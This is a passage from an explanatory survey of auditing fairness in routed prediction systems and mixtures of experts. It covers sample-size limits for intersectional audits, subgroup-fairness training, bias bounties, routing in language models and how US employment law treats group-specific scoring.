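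m = ln(1 + 4 × 2^k × (1 − 2v)²) / ln(1 + ε²)

Here k is the number of yes-or-no attributes, v is the chance of error the auditor will tolerate, and ε is the gain the auditor wants to confirm. With two attributes and a tolerated error of 25%, the numerator is ln(1 + 4 × 4 × 0.25) = ln 5 = 1.609. For a gain of 5 points, the denominator is ln(1.0025) = 0.0025, so the formula gives about 645 people in each of the four groups. For a gain of 1 point, it gives about 16,100.

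| Yes-or-no attributes | Groups | People per group, 5-point gain | People in total, 5-point gain | People per group, 1-point gain | People in total, 1-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 440 | 880 | 11,000 | 22,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 645 | 2,580 | 16,100 | 64,400 |
| 4 | 16 | 1,135 | 18,200 | 28,300 | 453,000 |
| 8 | 256 | 2,223 | 569,000 | 55,500 | 14.2 million |

The number of people needed per group rises slowly as attributes are added, but the total rises steeply because there are many more groups. The size of the gain matters even more, since detecting a gain one-fifth as large takes 25 times as many people.

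These figures are minimums. If the groups are smaller, for some populations every possible test will be wrong more than a quarter of the time. Reaching the minimum doesn't guarantee that any test will work. A 25% chance of error is also high, and an auditor who wanted 5% would need about 1,060 people per group instead of 645. Ustun and colleagues addressed a different question, but for four groups and a 10-point gain, the sample size they proved sufficient for separate models is about 46,800 people per group, compared with the minimum of 162 here.

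The formula also assumes the hardest case, in which exactly one of the two models is right about each person. Two models trained on similar records usually agree about most people, which makes the comparison less noisy. If exactly one model were right for only one person in five, the same calculation would require about 130 people per group rather than 645. An auditor should therefore count how often the two models disagree before deciding that a group is too small to check.

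### An intensive-care model that nobody could check

Cornelis and colleagues tried their method on hospital records from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients. They trained one model to predict whether a patient would stay longer than three days, and a second model that also received the patient's age band and race. The table shows the results for 13,337 patients whose records were not used in training.

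| Group | Patients | Change in error rate (points) | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, over 45 | 8,443 | −0.63 | 53 fewer |
| White, 18 to 45 | 1,146 | −0.44 | 5 fewer |
| Nonwhite, over 45 | 3,052 | +0.26 | 8 more |
| Nonwhite, 18 to 45 | 696 | +2.16 | 15 more |
| Everyone | 13,337 | −0.26 | 35 fewer |

The researchers wanted to know whether each group gained at least 0.2 points. Testing this takes about 402,000 patients per group according to the formula, but the smallest group had 696. They calculated that any test would be wrong more than 40% of the time for some populations. Even if the two models differed in accuracy on only one patient in ten, the test would need at least about 40,000 patients per group. They suggest keeping the model that doesn't use age and race.

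When they trained the models to predict the number of days instead, the same patients and attributes were enough. All four groups gained a little, and the calculated upper limit on the chance of error was below 5%. In the yes-or-no version, each patient's prediction can only become right, become wrong or stay the same, but a prediction in days can improve slightly. If most of these improvements are of similar size, a small average gain can be distinguished from noise. An auditor who can get the underlying number, such as days in hospital or units packed per hour, should therefore use it instead of a pass-or-fail result.

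### What the minimums imply for routed systems

These limits apply both to a set of submodels and to a single model that receives group membership as an input. They apply whether an auditor wants to prove that every group has gained or that some group has lost.

In the warehouse, the women's model made 13 more mistakes about 200 Black women than the pooled model did, a loss of 6.5 points. With four groups, the sample-size formula gives a requirement of about 380 people per group in the hardest case, and about 77 if one model is right and the other wrong about one person in five. Since 200 falls between these figures, the auditor might or might not be able to prove the harm.

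A company that routes only by sex can check its formulas for women and men with relatively few records, but it can't conclude from this that Black women gained. If it adds race, age and disability to the router to protect narrower groups, it has 16 groups to check instead of two, and it has to divide each group's records between training the submodel and auditing it. In hiring, the company has outcomes only for the people it hired. A finer router may well treat small groups better, but the company will find that harder to prove.

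### Searching for a group that nobody has named

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, study an auditor who has to search a large family of groups, such as every group defined by joining protected attributes with "and", instead of checking a given list. They measure unfairness to a group as its share of the population multiplied by the gap between its rate and the overall rate. If a tool passes 50% of applicants but only 30% of a group that makes up a fifth of them, the unfairness is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

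They find that data is not a large obstacle, since the number of records needed grows in proportion to the number of attributes rather than the number of groups. This seems to contradict the result about 8 billion people because they measure harm differently, multiplying it by the group's share of the population, which makes small groups matter less. If the auditor tolerates an unfairness of 0.01, no harm to the 248 Native American women in the PATTERN review would count, because they are 0.6% of the population and even a 100-point gap would come to only 0.006. Monteiro Paes and colleagues run out of people because they give every group the same protection.

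The obstacle for Kearns and colleagues is computing time. A computer can check the half a million combinations of 19 attributes one by one, but 40 attributes give more than a trillion. They proved that finding the worst-treated group is as hard as a well-known learning problem. In the example above, the tool passes 55% of the people outside the group. Someone who guesses "rejected" for group members and "passed" for everyone else is right 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Conversely, any rule that uses only protected attributes and predicts the tool's decisions better than chance identifies a group with an unusual pass rate.

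The auditor's task is therefore to train a model that predicts the software's decisions from protected attributes alone. Computer scientists call this agnostic learning, because it doesn't assume that any rule in the family predicts the decisions perfectly. Under standard assumptions, no fast method solves it every time, even for simple "and" rules. But ordinary training methods such as logistic regression often find good rules, and any good rule identifies an unfairly treated group.

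### The learner and the auditor

Kearns and colleagues use this to train fairer models through a game between two programs, an auditor and a learner. The auditor finds the group that the current model treats most unfairly. The learner then trains a new classifier that balances accuracy against unfairness to every group found so far. Next, the auditor finds the group treated most unfairly by the mixture of all the classifiers trained so far, and the process repeats. If both programs solve their tasks perfectly, the mixture approaches the most accurate mixture that keeps unfairness within the chosen limit. The finished system picks a classifier from the mixture at random for each decision, so two identical applicants could get different results.

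A year later, *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) tested a version of the game on four datasets, aiming to equalize false positive rates. In one, the task was to predict which of 1,994 US communities had high violent crime, and 18 attributes described the communities' racial makeup. The method cut unfairness from 0.026 to under 0.005. For a group making up a tenth of the data, that means the gap in false positive rates fell from 26 points to less than 5. The error rate rose from 12% to 16%.

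The researchers compared this with a method that equalized false positive rates on each attribute separately. On three of the four datasets, that method left much more unfairness in the subgroups. On the fourth, records of 2,053 law students, equalizing the rates on single attributes nearly achieved subgroup fairness as well. Fairness gerrymandering is therefore common in ordinary data but not universal.

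They also measured all 400 groups that two of the crime attributes could define throughout the game. The first model falsely labeled mostly white communities as violent more often than others. After a few rounds, the mixture made that mistake more often about mostly Black communities, and later about mostly white ones again, so anyone who stops after fixing one group may have moved the harm to another. The swings shrank, and after 1,301 rounds unfairness was below 0.0028 in all 400 groups.

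All these results come from the records used to train the models, so they don't show how fair the models would be to new people. On a dataset of 2,021 adults, the game had not settled after about 180,000 rounds. The auditor was an ordinary regression, which could have missed a badly treated group and made the model look fairer than it was.

Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, replace that auditor with an exact search. Their solver can prove that no group in the family is treated worse than the one it found, although the search may take very long when there are many attributes. They define groups by joining attributes with "and", such as white women over 60, because the weighted sums that Kearns and colleagues used can lump together parts of several groups. During training, they repeatedly add the worst-treated group to the model's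 constraints and solve again. Fewer than ten groups are often enough.

Exact search can't make up for missing records, and Němeček and colleagues acknowledge that some subgroups have too few for a reliable check. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) accept this limit in *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness*. Their training method enforces fairness only for subgroups above a chosen size and for all groups defined by a single attribute. A Black woman over 60 might then be protected as a woman, as a Black person and as someone over 60, but not as a member of the subgroup that combines all three.

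### Ignoring gaps that could be chance

A model trained to close every observed gap between groups will also be adjusted to close gaps that are only noise. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) defines the resolution limit of an intersectional audit as the point at which the uncertainty about a gap exceeds the gap itself. Some standard test datasets are far beyond this limit. One setup with census income data had 4,522 training records and 228 subgroups, an average of about 20 people per subgroup, only five of whom had the higher income. The researchers deliberately kept the training set small, but lenders and clinics often have no more data than that.

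Their remedy is a measure that counts only the part of a gap that chance can't explain. Suppose a tool's pass rate for Black women is 12 points below the rate for everyone else, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 20 points. The measure is 4 points, the low end of the interval. If the interval runs from −2 to 26 points, it includes zero, so the measure is zero.

They then built a training method that mostly ignores gaps no larger than chance would produce, and tested it on five datasets against a method that penalizes every gap. For each method, they chose the most accurate version that cut the measured gaps by at least half. The new method was more accurate on all five datasets, though only slightly on two. The comparison somewhat favored the new method, because the researchers scored both on the measure that the new one was designed to reduce.

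The clearest result came from 500 German credit records, where almost no gap could be distinguished from chance. As the researchers put more weight on fairness, their method's average prediction loss stayed at about 0.53. Without the method's check for whether a gap could be due to chance, the loss rose to about 0.69, the same as predicting 50% for every borrower. That version lost nearly all its predictive power in order to close gaps that may not have existed.

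But the credit subgroups averaged 16 people, so a serious harm to one of them would probably also have looked like chance. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can miss a real gap in a small group, and that their method then does little to close it. A result of zero can mean that the model is fair or that the group is tiny, so an auditor should publish the group's size and the width of the interval with it.

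### Separating interactions from added effects

Auditors who only want to know how a system responds to a label can avoid the shortage of people by running label-swap tests on as many invented applicants as they like. *LLM GerryMandering*, also from November 2026, used this approach to check how language models describe people, and found a different problem.

Many audits call a result intersectional if the model treats a combination of identities worse than either identity alone. Suppose a model rates women 3 points higher than men on anxiety, and Muslims 4 points higher than Hindus on depression. A Muslim woman then differs from a Hindu man by 3 points on one scale and 4 on the other, a Euclidean distance of 5. The audit flags Muslim women because 5 is more than either identity produces alone, even though the distance only combines the two separate effects.

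The researchers built 150 artificial datasets in which each identity had its own effect but identities did not interact. The usual criterion wrongly flagged an average of 66.1 of the 738 subgroups in each dataset. The researchers' own method predicts each subgroup's result by adding up the effects of its separate identities, then tests whether the real result differs from that sum. It wrongly flagged an average of 0.09 subgroups per dataset. When the researchers added real interactions, their method found 84% of them. The usual criterion, after they corrected its false alarms, found 32%, partly because it misses interactions when two identities push a score in opposite directions.

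The researchers then wrote descriptions of 10,000 fictional Indian people with six attributes, including caste, religion and sexual orientation, and had 13 open language models answer 82 personality and mood questions about each person. Their method flagged 3.0% of subgroups on average, compared with 7.1% for the usual criterion, and both methods flagged only about nine of the same subgroups per model. The largest interactions involved gender identity and sexual orientation. Even with 10,000 people, 47 combinations of caste and class had fewer than 50 members, so the researchers left them out. When they wrote matched descriptions to test one of these combinations, they found an interaction in 12 of the 13 models.

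The method is less reliable when answers are rounded to a few whole numbers, as questionnaire answers usually are. With such answers, it raised at least one false alarm in 20% of the artificial datasets instead of the intended 5%, though the published alternatives did so in at least 73%. The researchers stress that they measured the traits that models attribute to people, not harm.

Someone looking for harm may not need to distinguish an interaction from a sum of separate effects. If a tool deducts points for being a woman and more for being Black, a Black woman loses both and may miss the pass mark even though there is no interaction. The distinction is more useful for choosing a repair. Removing each single-attribute effect would help her, but it would do nothing for the Black women in the warehouse. Their 22.5% error rate was entirely an interaction, since the rates for women and for Black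 applicants were both 12.5%.

### Repairing a model group by group

Some methods both find harmed subgroups and correct the model's errors on them. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced multicalibration, which requires a model's probabilities to be right, within a small tolerance, for every group in a large collection, not just on average. These groups may overlap and can include any large group that a simple enough program can pick out. The paper proves that a model meeting this requirement always exists and is only slightly more complicated than the descriptions of the groups.

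A developer can reach this state through repeated corrections. Suppose the warehouse's model gives some Black women a 60% chance of doing well, and 75% of them do. Raising their estimate to 75% and leaving everyone else's alone reduces their average squared error by 0.15², or 0.0225. If they are 5% of applicants, the overall average falls by about 0.0011. That average starts no higher than 1 and can't fall below zero, so fewer than 900 corrections of this size are possible. Each search for a group to correct is the same hard learning problem as before, and a model that passes can still have unequal error rates, as any calibrated model can.

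In a bias bounty, outsiders search for the harmed groups. Software companies have long paid outsiders to report security flaws, and Twitter has run a similar scheme for bias. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (2022) describes how a company could run a bounty for a prediction model. A participant submits a rule that picks out a group and a model that predicts better for that group. The company multiplies the group's share of the population by the reduction in the group's error rate, using records the participant hasn't seen. If the result reaches a threshold ε, the company adopts the new model for that group.

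Suppose a participant submits "Black women" and the pooled model to the warehouse. Black women are 10% of applicants and their error rate falls by 6.5 points, so the product is 0.0065. A company with a threshold of 0.005 would accept this, but one with a threshold of 0.02 would not. The accepted model becomes a decision list, a series of rules that the software checks from the top:

1. If the applicant is a Black woman, use the pooled model.
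2. Otherwise, if the applicant is a woman, use the women's formula.
3. Otherwise, use the men's formula.

A later submission can undo the gains from an earlier one. For example, a new model might be better for applicants over 60 as a whole but worse for the Black women among them. If Black women lose their earlier gains as a result, the company adds a rule that sends them back to the earlier version of the list. Every accepted change reduces the overall error by at least ε/2, where ε is the threshold, so the list can't grow beyond 2/ε entries. For a threshold of 0.005, the limit is 400.

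Such a list is a router, and each repair adds a submodel or sends a new group to an existing one. This suggests that explicit routing can correct harm that a coarser router hides. Nobody has to decide in advance which intersections matter, because participants can propose any group and each proposal is tested against the records. People outside the group keep the predictions they had. Each repair also lowers the overall error, whereas the game between learner and auditor made the crime model less accurate. But a repair for a group that already gets accurate predictions can widen the gap between groups, so the list improves predictions without necessarily making them more equal.

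The company also decides what to pay for and what to fix. According to *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025), critics see a conflict of interest in companies running their own bounties, and point out that companies have little incentive to act on the reports. The critics want communities to own the schemes and outsiders to press companies to use the results.

The main technical risk is overfitting. Kearns and colleagues note that one could accuse any imperfect model of being unfair to the group of people it got wrong. A participant who submitted a list of those people would appear to have found a large failure, but the repair would be useless for new applicants. The company can require a short rule that defines each group and test each submission on fresh records. Even then, if 100 people submit worthless repairs and each has a 1% chance of passing the test, there is a 63% chance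 that at least one passes. Participants who can see which submissions pass can also tailor their next attempts to the company's records.

A higher threshold reduces this risk but rules out repairs for small groups. Even at a threshold of 0.005, a repair for a group of four among the warehouse's 2,000 applicants could never qualify, because correcting mistakes about all four would reduce the overall error by only 0.002.

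## What changes when the model learns its own routes?

Most of the routers so far have followed a rule that someone could read, such as "score women with the women's formula". A neural network can instead learn its routes from the training data, without anyone naming the groups. An auditor then has no rule to read and often no group label to swap, so they need another way to check whether the routes correlate with sex, race or age.

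### How a gate sets its weights

In a mixture of experts, the gate and the experts usually receive the same information about a person. The gate rates each expert, then converts the ratings into the weights for the weighted sum:

- weight of expert i: g(i) = exp(a(i)) / [exp(a(1)) + ... + exp(a(N))]
- final prediction: g(1) × o(1) + ... + g(N) × o(N)

Here a(i) is the gate's rating of expert i, o(i) is that expert's prediction, and N is the number of experts. Suppose the warehouse's gate rates the formula that suits women at 0 and the other formula at 0.405. Since exp(0) = 1 and exp(0.405) = 1.5, the weights are 1/2.5 = 0.4 and 1.5/2.5 = 0.6, which give Ana a score of 56.8. If mentioning netball adds 1.25 to the rating of the formula that suits women, its weight rises to 0.7 and Ana gets an interview.

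The training algorithm sets these ratings. For each past employee, it adjusts the gate and the experts together to reduce the error, which moves weight toward whichever expert predicted that person better. If one expert works better for women, and 90 of the 100 people who list netball are women, then giving that expert more weight for netball players reduces the error. The gate therefore begins to track sex, even though no record included it.

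A single clue has little effect. With 1,000 applicants, half of them women, that formula would get an average weight of 0.45 for women and 0.41 for men. But a gate that combined dozens of clues from a résumé could separate the sexes almost completely. To detect this, an auditor has to learn the applicants' sex from another source and compare the average weights for women and men.

### Four experts for photographs of faces

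Hwang tested learned routing on CelebA, a collection of face photographs with labels such as "male", "young", "attractive" and "big nose". An image network turns each photograph into 512 numbers, which go to the gate and to four small experts. The gate doesn't receive the sex or age labels. The system predicts whether a photograph is labeled "attractive" or, in a second task, "big nose".

Hwang measures the gap between men and women by comparing the system's accuracy for each sex among faces with the same true label, then averaging the sizes of the differences. Suppose the system correctly classifies 90% of the women and 70% of the men labeled attractive, and 65% of the women and 85% of the men not labeled attractive. Both differences are 20 points, so the gap is 20 points.

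| Task | System | Gap by sex (points) | Accuracy, sex test | Gap by age (points) | Accuracy, age test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive | No experts | 27.8 | 79.6% | 16.8 | 79.8% |
| Attractive | Four experts | 13.3 | 81.0% | 22.4 | 81.1% |
| Attractive | Four experts, corrected | 4.1 | 80.0% | 8.3 | 79.8% |
| Big nose | No experts | 17.6 | 84.0% | 14.7 | 84.5% |
| Big nose | Four experts | 16.0 | 84.1% | 14.1 | 84.3% |
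| Big nose | Four experts, corrected | 4.5 | 80.1% | 3.3 | 80.8% |

Adding experts halved the gap by sex on the first task but widened the gap by age, and it made little difference on the second. Hwang blames the remaining gaps on unbalanced training data. If most photographs come from a few subgroups, the gate learns mainly from those and comes to rely on particular experts for particular subgroups, while other experts contribute little.

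The correction has two parts. The first, reweighting, makes photographs from rare subgroups count more in training. If the data has four times as many attractive women as attractive men, each photograph of an attractive man counts four times as much as one of an attractive woman. The second rewards the gate for spreading its weights across the experts. The reward grows with the entropy of the weights, −Σ g(i) ln g(i), which is zero when one expert gets all the weight and 1.39 when each of the four gets 0.25.

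Nearly all the improvement came from reweighting. In the one case where Hwang tested the parts separately, attractiveness by sex, reweighting alone cut the gap from 13.3 points to 4.2, and adding the spread-out gate lowered it to 4.1. A difference of 0.1 could easily come from chance in training. Hwang doesn't report the result of reweighting data for a network without experts, so the experiment can't show that routing caused the gap.

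The correction also lowered accuracy on the nose task by about four points. In the same comparison, SHaSAM, a method that doesn't use experts, reduced the gap by sex on that task to 3.3 points with an accuracy of 84.7%.

Hwang describes the subgroups as intersections, but each one combines the true label with a single attribute, such as attractive men. The experiment doesn't compare young women with older women, and it leaves out race. The corrected system could therefore have the same kind of hidden gap as the warehouse's two formulas.

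### Can gate weights serve as an audit record?

Hwang's claim that auditors can learn from the gate's weights has some value. An auditor who finds that the gate relies on the third expert for older men can test that expert on its own.

But equal weights don't guarantee equal treatment, because the experts receive the same information as the gate. Suppose the warehouse's gate gives both experts a weight of 0.5 for every applicant. If one expert rewards football and the other penalizes career breaks, women will do worse, and you won't be able to tell from the gate's log.

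Uneven weights don't prove harm either. According to Hwang, reweighting alone doesn't control how concentrated the routing is, yet the gap in error rates had already fallen to 4.2 points at that stage. Rewarding the model for spreading the weights also makes the log look more balanced, whether or not the errors are. An auditor still has to count errors by group, which requires the same labels and outcomes as before.

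### Learning the groups without demographic data

Cai and colleagues designed their system for developers who have no demographic data, such as when privacy rules require hospitals to remove it. A small neural network, the group classifier, assigns each person to a route, and each route has its own logistic regression. The researchers remove the protected attributes from the inputs and train all the parts together.

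The training objective rewards rationality and envy-freeness, applied to learned routes instead of demographic groups. If R(k, h) is the error rate of model h on route k, the objective is:

average over routes k of { [R(k, pooled) − R(k, own)] + average over all route models j of [R(k, j) − R(k, own)] }

Suppose there are two routes. On the first, the pooled model is wrong 20% of the time, the route's own model 15%, and the other route's model 25%. The first bracket is 20 − 15 = 5 points. The second is also 5, the average of 0 for the route's own model and 10 for the other. If the error rates on the second route are 20%, 18% and 22%, in the same order, it contributes 2 + 2 = 4 points. The objective is the average of 10 and 4, which is 7. The researchers train on a smoother version of this formula. They also had to penalize uneven splits between routes, because the group classifier tended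 to send most people down one route.

The study compared two learned routes with a pooled model and with separate models for two groups defined by one protected attribute. The no-harm rate in the table is the share of people for whom no other model in the system would have done better than the one they got.

| Data | Attribute used for the split | Accuracy, pooled model | Accuracy, split by attribute | Accuracy, learned routes | No-harm rate, split by attribute | No-harm rate, learned routes |
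|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Race | 81.3% | 80.7% | 83.4% | 91.6% | 90.7% |
| German credit | Sex | 70.7% | 65.9% | 74.2% | 78.9% | 90.6% |
| Bank marketing | Age | 88.9% | 88.8% | 90.2% | 93.4% | 97.7% |

The learned routes were the most accurate in all three datasets. Splitting the 1,000 German credit records by sex made predictions almost five points worse than the pooled model's, while the learned split made them 3.5 points better. Cai and colleagues chose the settings that gave their method its best no-harm rate on each dataset, so the results probably overstate its performance slightly.

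They then looked at who was on each route in data about criminal defendants. One route had an especially high share of nonwhite men under 45, and the other had an especially high share of nonwhite women aged 25 to 45. The routes reflected race, sex and age even though none of them was an input. According to the researchers' theory, the method can reproduce a split by a protected attribute if the other inputs fully reveal it, so a company that has never recorded sex could be routing by it without knowing.

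To see how much of the benefit came from these demographic patterns, the researchers built a split by hand, with all nonwhite men under 45 in one group, all nonwhite women aged 25 to 45 in the other, and everyone else assigned at random. Its accuracy was 62.5%, compared with 62.0% for a split by race and 64.7% for the learned routes. The hand-built split therefore recovered only about a fifth of the learned routes' gain over the split by race, and even that half-point could be noise, since results varied by more than a point between random divisions of the data.

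Learned routes are harder to audit than a rule. The log records that Ana took route 1, but route 1 isn't a named group, and after retraining it may contain different people. The no-harm condition also applies only to whole routes, so a route could pass while its model harmed the Black women on it, as the women's formula did. The company couldn't check for this because it lacks demographic data, which is why it chose this method. But learned routes can follow combinations of attributes that nobody thought to name, and they don't leave a small group with a model trained on 50 records.

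### Limiting what the gate can use

Germino, Moniz and Chawla (2024) tried to control how protected attributes affect routing by building a label-swap test into the router of their system, *FairMOE*. The system has seven experts, from simple decision trees to complex models. For each person, it copies the record with every other combination of protected attributes and keeps the experts whose answers change least. With sex and race there are three copies, so an expert whose answer stays the same for two of them scores 0.67. The system then picks the expert most likely to be right about that person from those with the highest score.

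The researchers ranked 19 methods on nine datasets, with 1 as the best rank. Adding the swap test improved the system's average rank for fairness from 10.6 to 7.3 but worsened its average rank for predictive performance from 8.2 to 9.5. A single expert decides each case, and about 63% of the time it was a model the researchers consider interpretable, so an auditor can often examine the actual reason for a decision. But the system needs everyone's protected attributes. The copies in the swap test differ only in those attributes, so an expert that relies entirely on netball would get a perfect score on it. The researchers also measured fairness for only one attribute at a time, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

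In *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the gate, but not the experts, access to protected attributes. Their training objective gives 95% of the weight to average error and 5% to error on the worst-served learned group. They audit the model on demographic groups that it never received as labels, so they don't judge it only by its own routes. On three datasets, the better of their two versions cut the worst group's squared error by 2%, 17% and 11% compared with a network that had no access to the attributes.

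Even if the experts don't use sex, it can still affect the result through the weights the gate gives them. If the experts score Ana at 64 and 52, and changing her recorded sex to male reverses the weights from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.3 and 0.7, her score drops from 60.4 to 55.6 and she loses the interview. In one version, the gate receives only the protected attributes. If these are categories such as sex and race, everyone with the same combination gets the same weights, and an auditor can list them all in a short table that is almost as easy to read as a written rule.

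In *FairSMOE*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tried to make the gate less sensitive to the attributes. Their system classifies images of skin lesions, and the attributes are sex, age band and the lesion's place on the body. Extra classifiers try to predict the attributes from the gate's features, and a training penalty pushes the features toward making those predictions fail. The classifiers' outputs also feed into the routing, so the gate isn't simply blind to the attributes. An ordinary mixture of experts was 74.5% accurate and scored 0.773 on a measure of equality where higher is better. The full system reached 77.3% and 0.801, and without the routing changes it reached 76.1% and 0.781. The ordinary gate made similar choices for all three attributes and overused a few experts, which is a different problem from the one Hwang found.

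Zhao and Ng (2026), in *A Model Ensemble-Based Post-Processing Framework for Fairness-Aware Prediction*, add a gate to an existing model. The gate blends the model's prediction with that of a much simpler model. For criminal defendants, the simple model uses only the degree of the charge. If the original model predicts a risk of 80%, the simple one predicts 60%, and the gate gives the original a weight of 0.75, the result is 75%. Training penalizes differences between groups' average predictions, but the gate doesn't need anyone's sex or race afterward. Zhao and Ng warn that the simple model's inputs may still be proxies for those traits.

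| Approach | Protected attribute in training | Protected attribute when scoring a person | What an auditor can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighted data and a spread-out gate | Yes | No | Average weights by group, if someone has the labels |
| Learned routes without demographic data | No | No | Route numbers without names |
| Experts chosen by a swap test | Yes | Yes | The one expert that decided, and its answers for the swapped copies |
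| Attribute goes to the gate only | Yes | Yes | How the weights change with the label |
| Penalty on gate features that reveal the attribute | Yes | Predicted from the image | How well the features still reveal the attribute |
| Blend with a simpler model | Yes | No | How far the gate moved each prediction |

### Routing inside language models

Large language models use mixtures of experts mainly to reduce computation. Their gates pick a few experts for each token, which is a word or part of a word, and skip the rest. OLMoE, an open model, has 16 layers with 64 experts each, and the gate in each layer picks eight. A 500-token request therefore involves 8,000 routing decisions, none of which corresponds to anything like a separate formula for women.

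Lee, Jang and Choi (2026), in *Limited Stereotype Control Through Routing Reweighting in MoE Language Models*, compared the routes for neutral prompts such as "The doctor said that" with the routes for versions that add a word such as "female". All five models they tested routed the two kinds of prompt differently. The added word also makes the prompt longer, which may explain part of the difference.

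They then tested whether the experts that react most to identity words are also responsible for stereotypes. If so, reducing those experts' weights should reduce stereotyping. They used 1,508 pairs of sentences, one more stereotypical than the other, and counted how often a model rated the stereotypical one as more likely. A model with no preference would score 50%.

In OLMoE, the routing change altered which experts were selected for 99.7% of tokens in the layer where the researchers applied it, but the score fell only from 68.4% to 67.8%. The largest drop in any model was 1.3 points, and random changes to the routing had effects of similar size. The averages also combined increases and decreases. OLMoE's preference for stereotypes about disability rose by 3.3 points while its overall score fell, although that rise represents only two of 60 pairs.

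This weakens the case for using routing as an audit record, at least for language models. Different routes show that the gates respond to the word "female", but not which experts produce a stereotype. Lee and colleagues tested only one kind of intervention, in English, so a method that adjusts the routing for each token might do better.

Routes also differ by language, which can be a proxy for national origin. *Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation* (2026) reports that a fairly small set of OLMoE's experts handled non-English text, especially in the later layers, and that English text took different routes. Czech and Slovak had very similar routes, while Hindi and Catalan had very different ones. Shared vocabulary seemed to affect how similar the routes were more than language family did. Further training on several languages spread the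 work over more experts.

Neither study shows whether a question written in African American English would reach different experts than the same question in standard English, or whether it would get a worse answer. Lee and colleagues also varied the people mentioned in a prompt, not the people writing it.

### Routers in front of whole models

A company can also put a router in front of several complete models or sets of rules. A cost-saving router estimates how hard a request is and sends the easy ones to a cheaper model. An age router estimates how old a chatbot's user is and applies stricter rules to anyone it takes for a minor. Either router makes one choice per request or user, and the company can log that choice far more easily than thousands of choices inside a network. An auditor can test a cost-saving router by sending the same question in two dialects and checking which model answers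 each version.

The company should report the age router's error rates for each group. Suppose a chatbot has 9,000 adult users and 1,000 minors, and the router correctly flags 900 of the minors but also flags 450 of the adults. A third of the people under the stricter rules are then adults. The company could accurately report that the router misjudges 5% of adults. But if 1,500 of the adults write in a second language, and the router flags 15% of them and 3% of the other 7,500, it wrongly flags 225 people in each group. Second-language writers would then make up half of the adults wrongly flagged, though they are only a sixth of all adults.

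Letting adults prove their age would correct individual mistakes without revealing this pattern. If second-language writers are less likely to notice the stricter rules, or to have an identity document that the company accepts, their share of the appeals will be smaller than their share of the mistakes. To detect the pattern, the company would have to verify the ages of a random sample of users, including people who never appealed, and record which language each of them normally uses.

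## When does US law treat group routing as disparate treatment?

The United States has no single rule on group routing because employers, lenders and government agencies are subject to different laws, and each law is stricter about some attributes than others. A lender can legally use a separate scorecard for applicants in their twenties but not for women. The FBI can legally require more push-ups from men than from women, but the warehouse company would probably lose a lawsuit over its two formulas.

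### Employment tests scored by race or sex

Title VII's main provision, 42 U.S.C. § 2000e–2, bars employers from refusing to hire anyone because of race, color, religion, sex, or national origin. It also bars them from classifying applicants on those grounds in ways that tend to deprive anyone of job opportunities. Since Congress strengthened the law in 1991, an applicant can win by showing that a protected attribute was "a motivating factor", even if the employer had other reasons, and an employer can't defend intentional discrimination as a business necessity.

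Under the 1991 amendments, employers also may not adjust the scores of employment-related tests, use different cutoffs or "otherwise alter the results" on the basis of the same five characteristics. Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, explains that Congress had race-norming in mind. By the late 1980s, the most widely used employment test in the country was the Labor Department's General Aptitude Test Battery, and the department ranked people within their own racial group before referring them to employers. A raw score of 300 might put a white candidate at the 45th percentile and a Black candidate at the 83rd.

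Bent thinks the ban also covers tests that an employer weights differently by group for good statistical reasons. He imagines a city that promotes firefighters using a written exam and a field test. The written exam predicts success for white candidates, and the field test predicts it for nonwhite ones. The city therefore weights the written exam 75% and the field test 25% for white candidates, and reverses the weights for nonwhite candidates. A white candidate who scores 80 on the written exam and 60 on the field test gets a total of 60 + 15 = 75, while a nonwhite candidate with the same scores gets 20 + 45 = 65. The two sets of weights are decoupled classifiers with two inputs each. Bent concludes that the city would violate Title VII, even if it adopted the weights as part of an otherwise valid affirmative action plan. He cites *Dean v. City of Shreveport* (2006), in which a federal appeals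 court ruled that separating civil service exam scores by race and sex amounted to using different cutoffs.

It is less clear whether the ban covers machine-learning models. Bent argues that it doesn't, because Congress wrote "employment related tests" here but used the broader phrase "employment practice" elsewhere in Title VII. The 1991 debates were also about norming ability tests, not software that learns which inputs predict success in each group. The law professor Pauline Kim similarly suggests in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that a model may fall outside the ban if it uses historical data, such as the contents of a résumé, rather than answers to assigned tasks.

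The warehouse company would have trouble using this argument, because its two formulas give different weights to a test score, one of the software's inputs. If the company dropped the test and scored only résumés, it could argue that the score-adjustment ban no longer applied, but the general ban on sex discrimination would still apply.

### Pension contributions and the life tables

The most important case on the general ban concerned a form of group routing that was accurate on average. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power ran a pension fund for about 2,000 women and 10,000 men. It calculated from mortality tables and its own records that its female employees would live a few years longer than the men on average, so their pensions would cost more. It therefore took 14.84% more from a woman's pay than from a comparable man's, though both would receive the same monthly pension.

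In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* that requiring women to contribute more than men to a pension plan violated Title VII. The justices accepted that women as a class live longer than men, but the statute protects individuals, and many women die younger than the average man. Those women would have taken home less pay without getting the longer pension that was supposed to make up for it.

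The department also argued that women as a class lost nothing, because their longer pensions offset the higher contributions. The Court replied that evidence about the class could not defeat the claim that the department had discriminated against each woman in it, and that Title VII contained no defense based on cost. The justices saw nothing unusual in men subsidizing women's pensions, since in any group insurance healthy people subsidize the less healthy and unmarried workers subsidize the pensions of married ones. They added that men's heavier smoking might explain a significant part of the difference in life expectancy, so a table split by sex could attribute the effects of smoking to sex.

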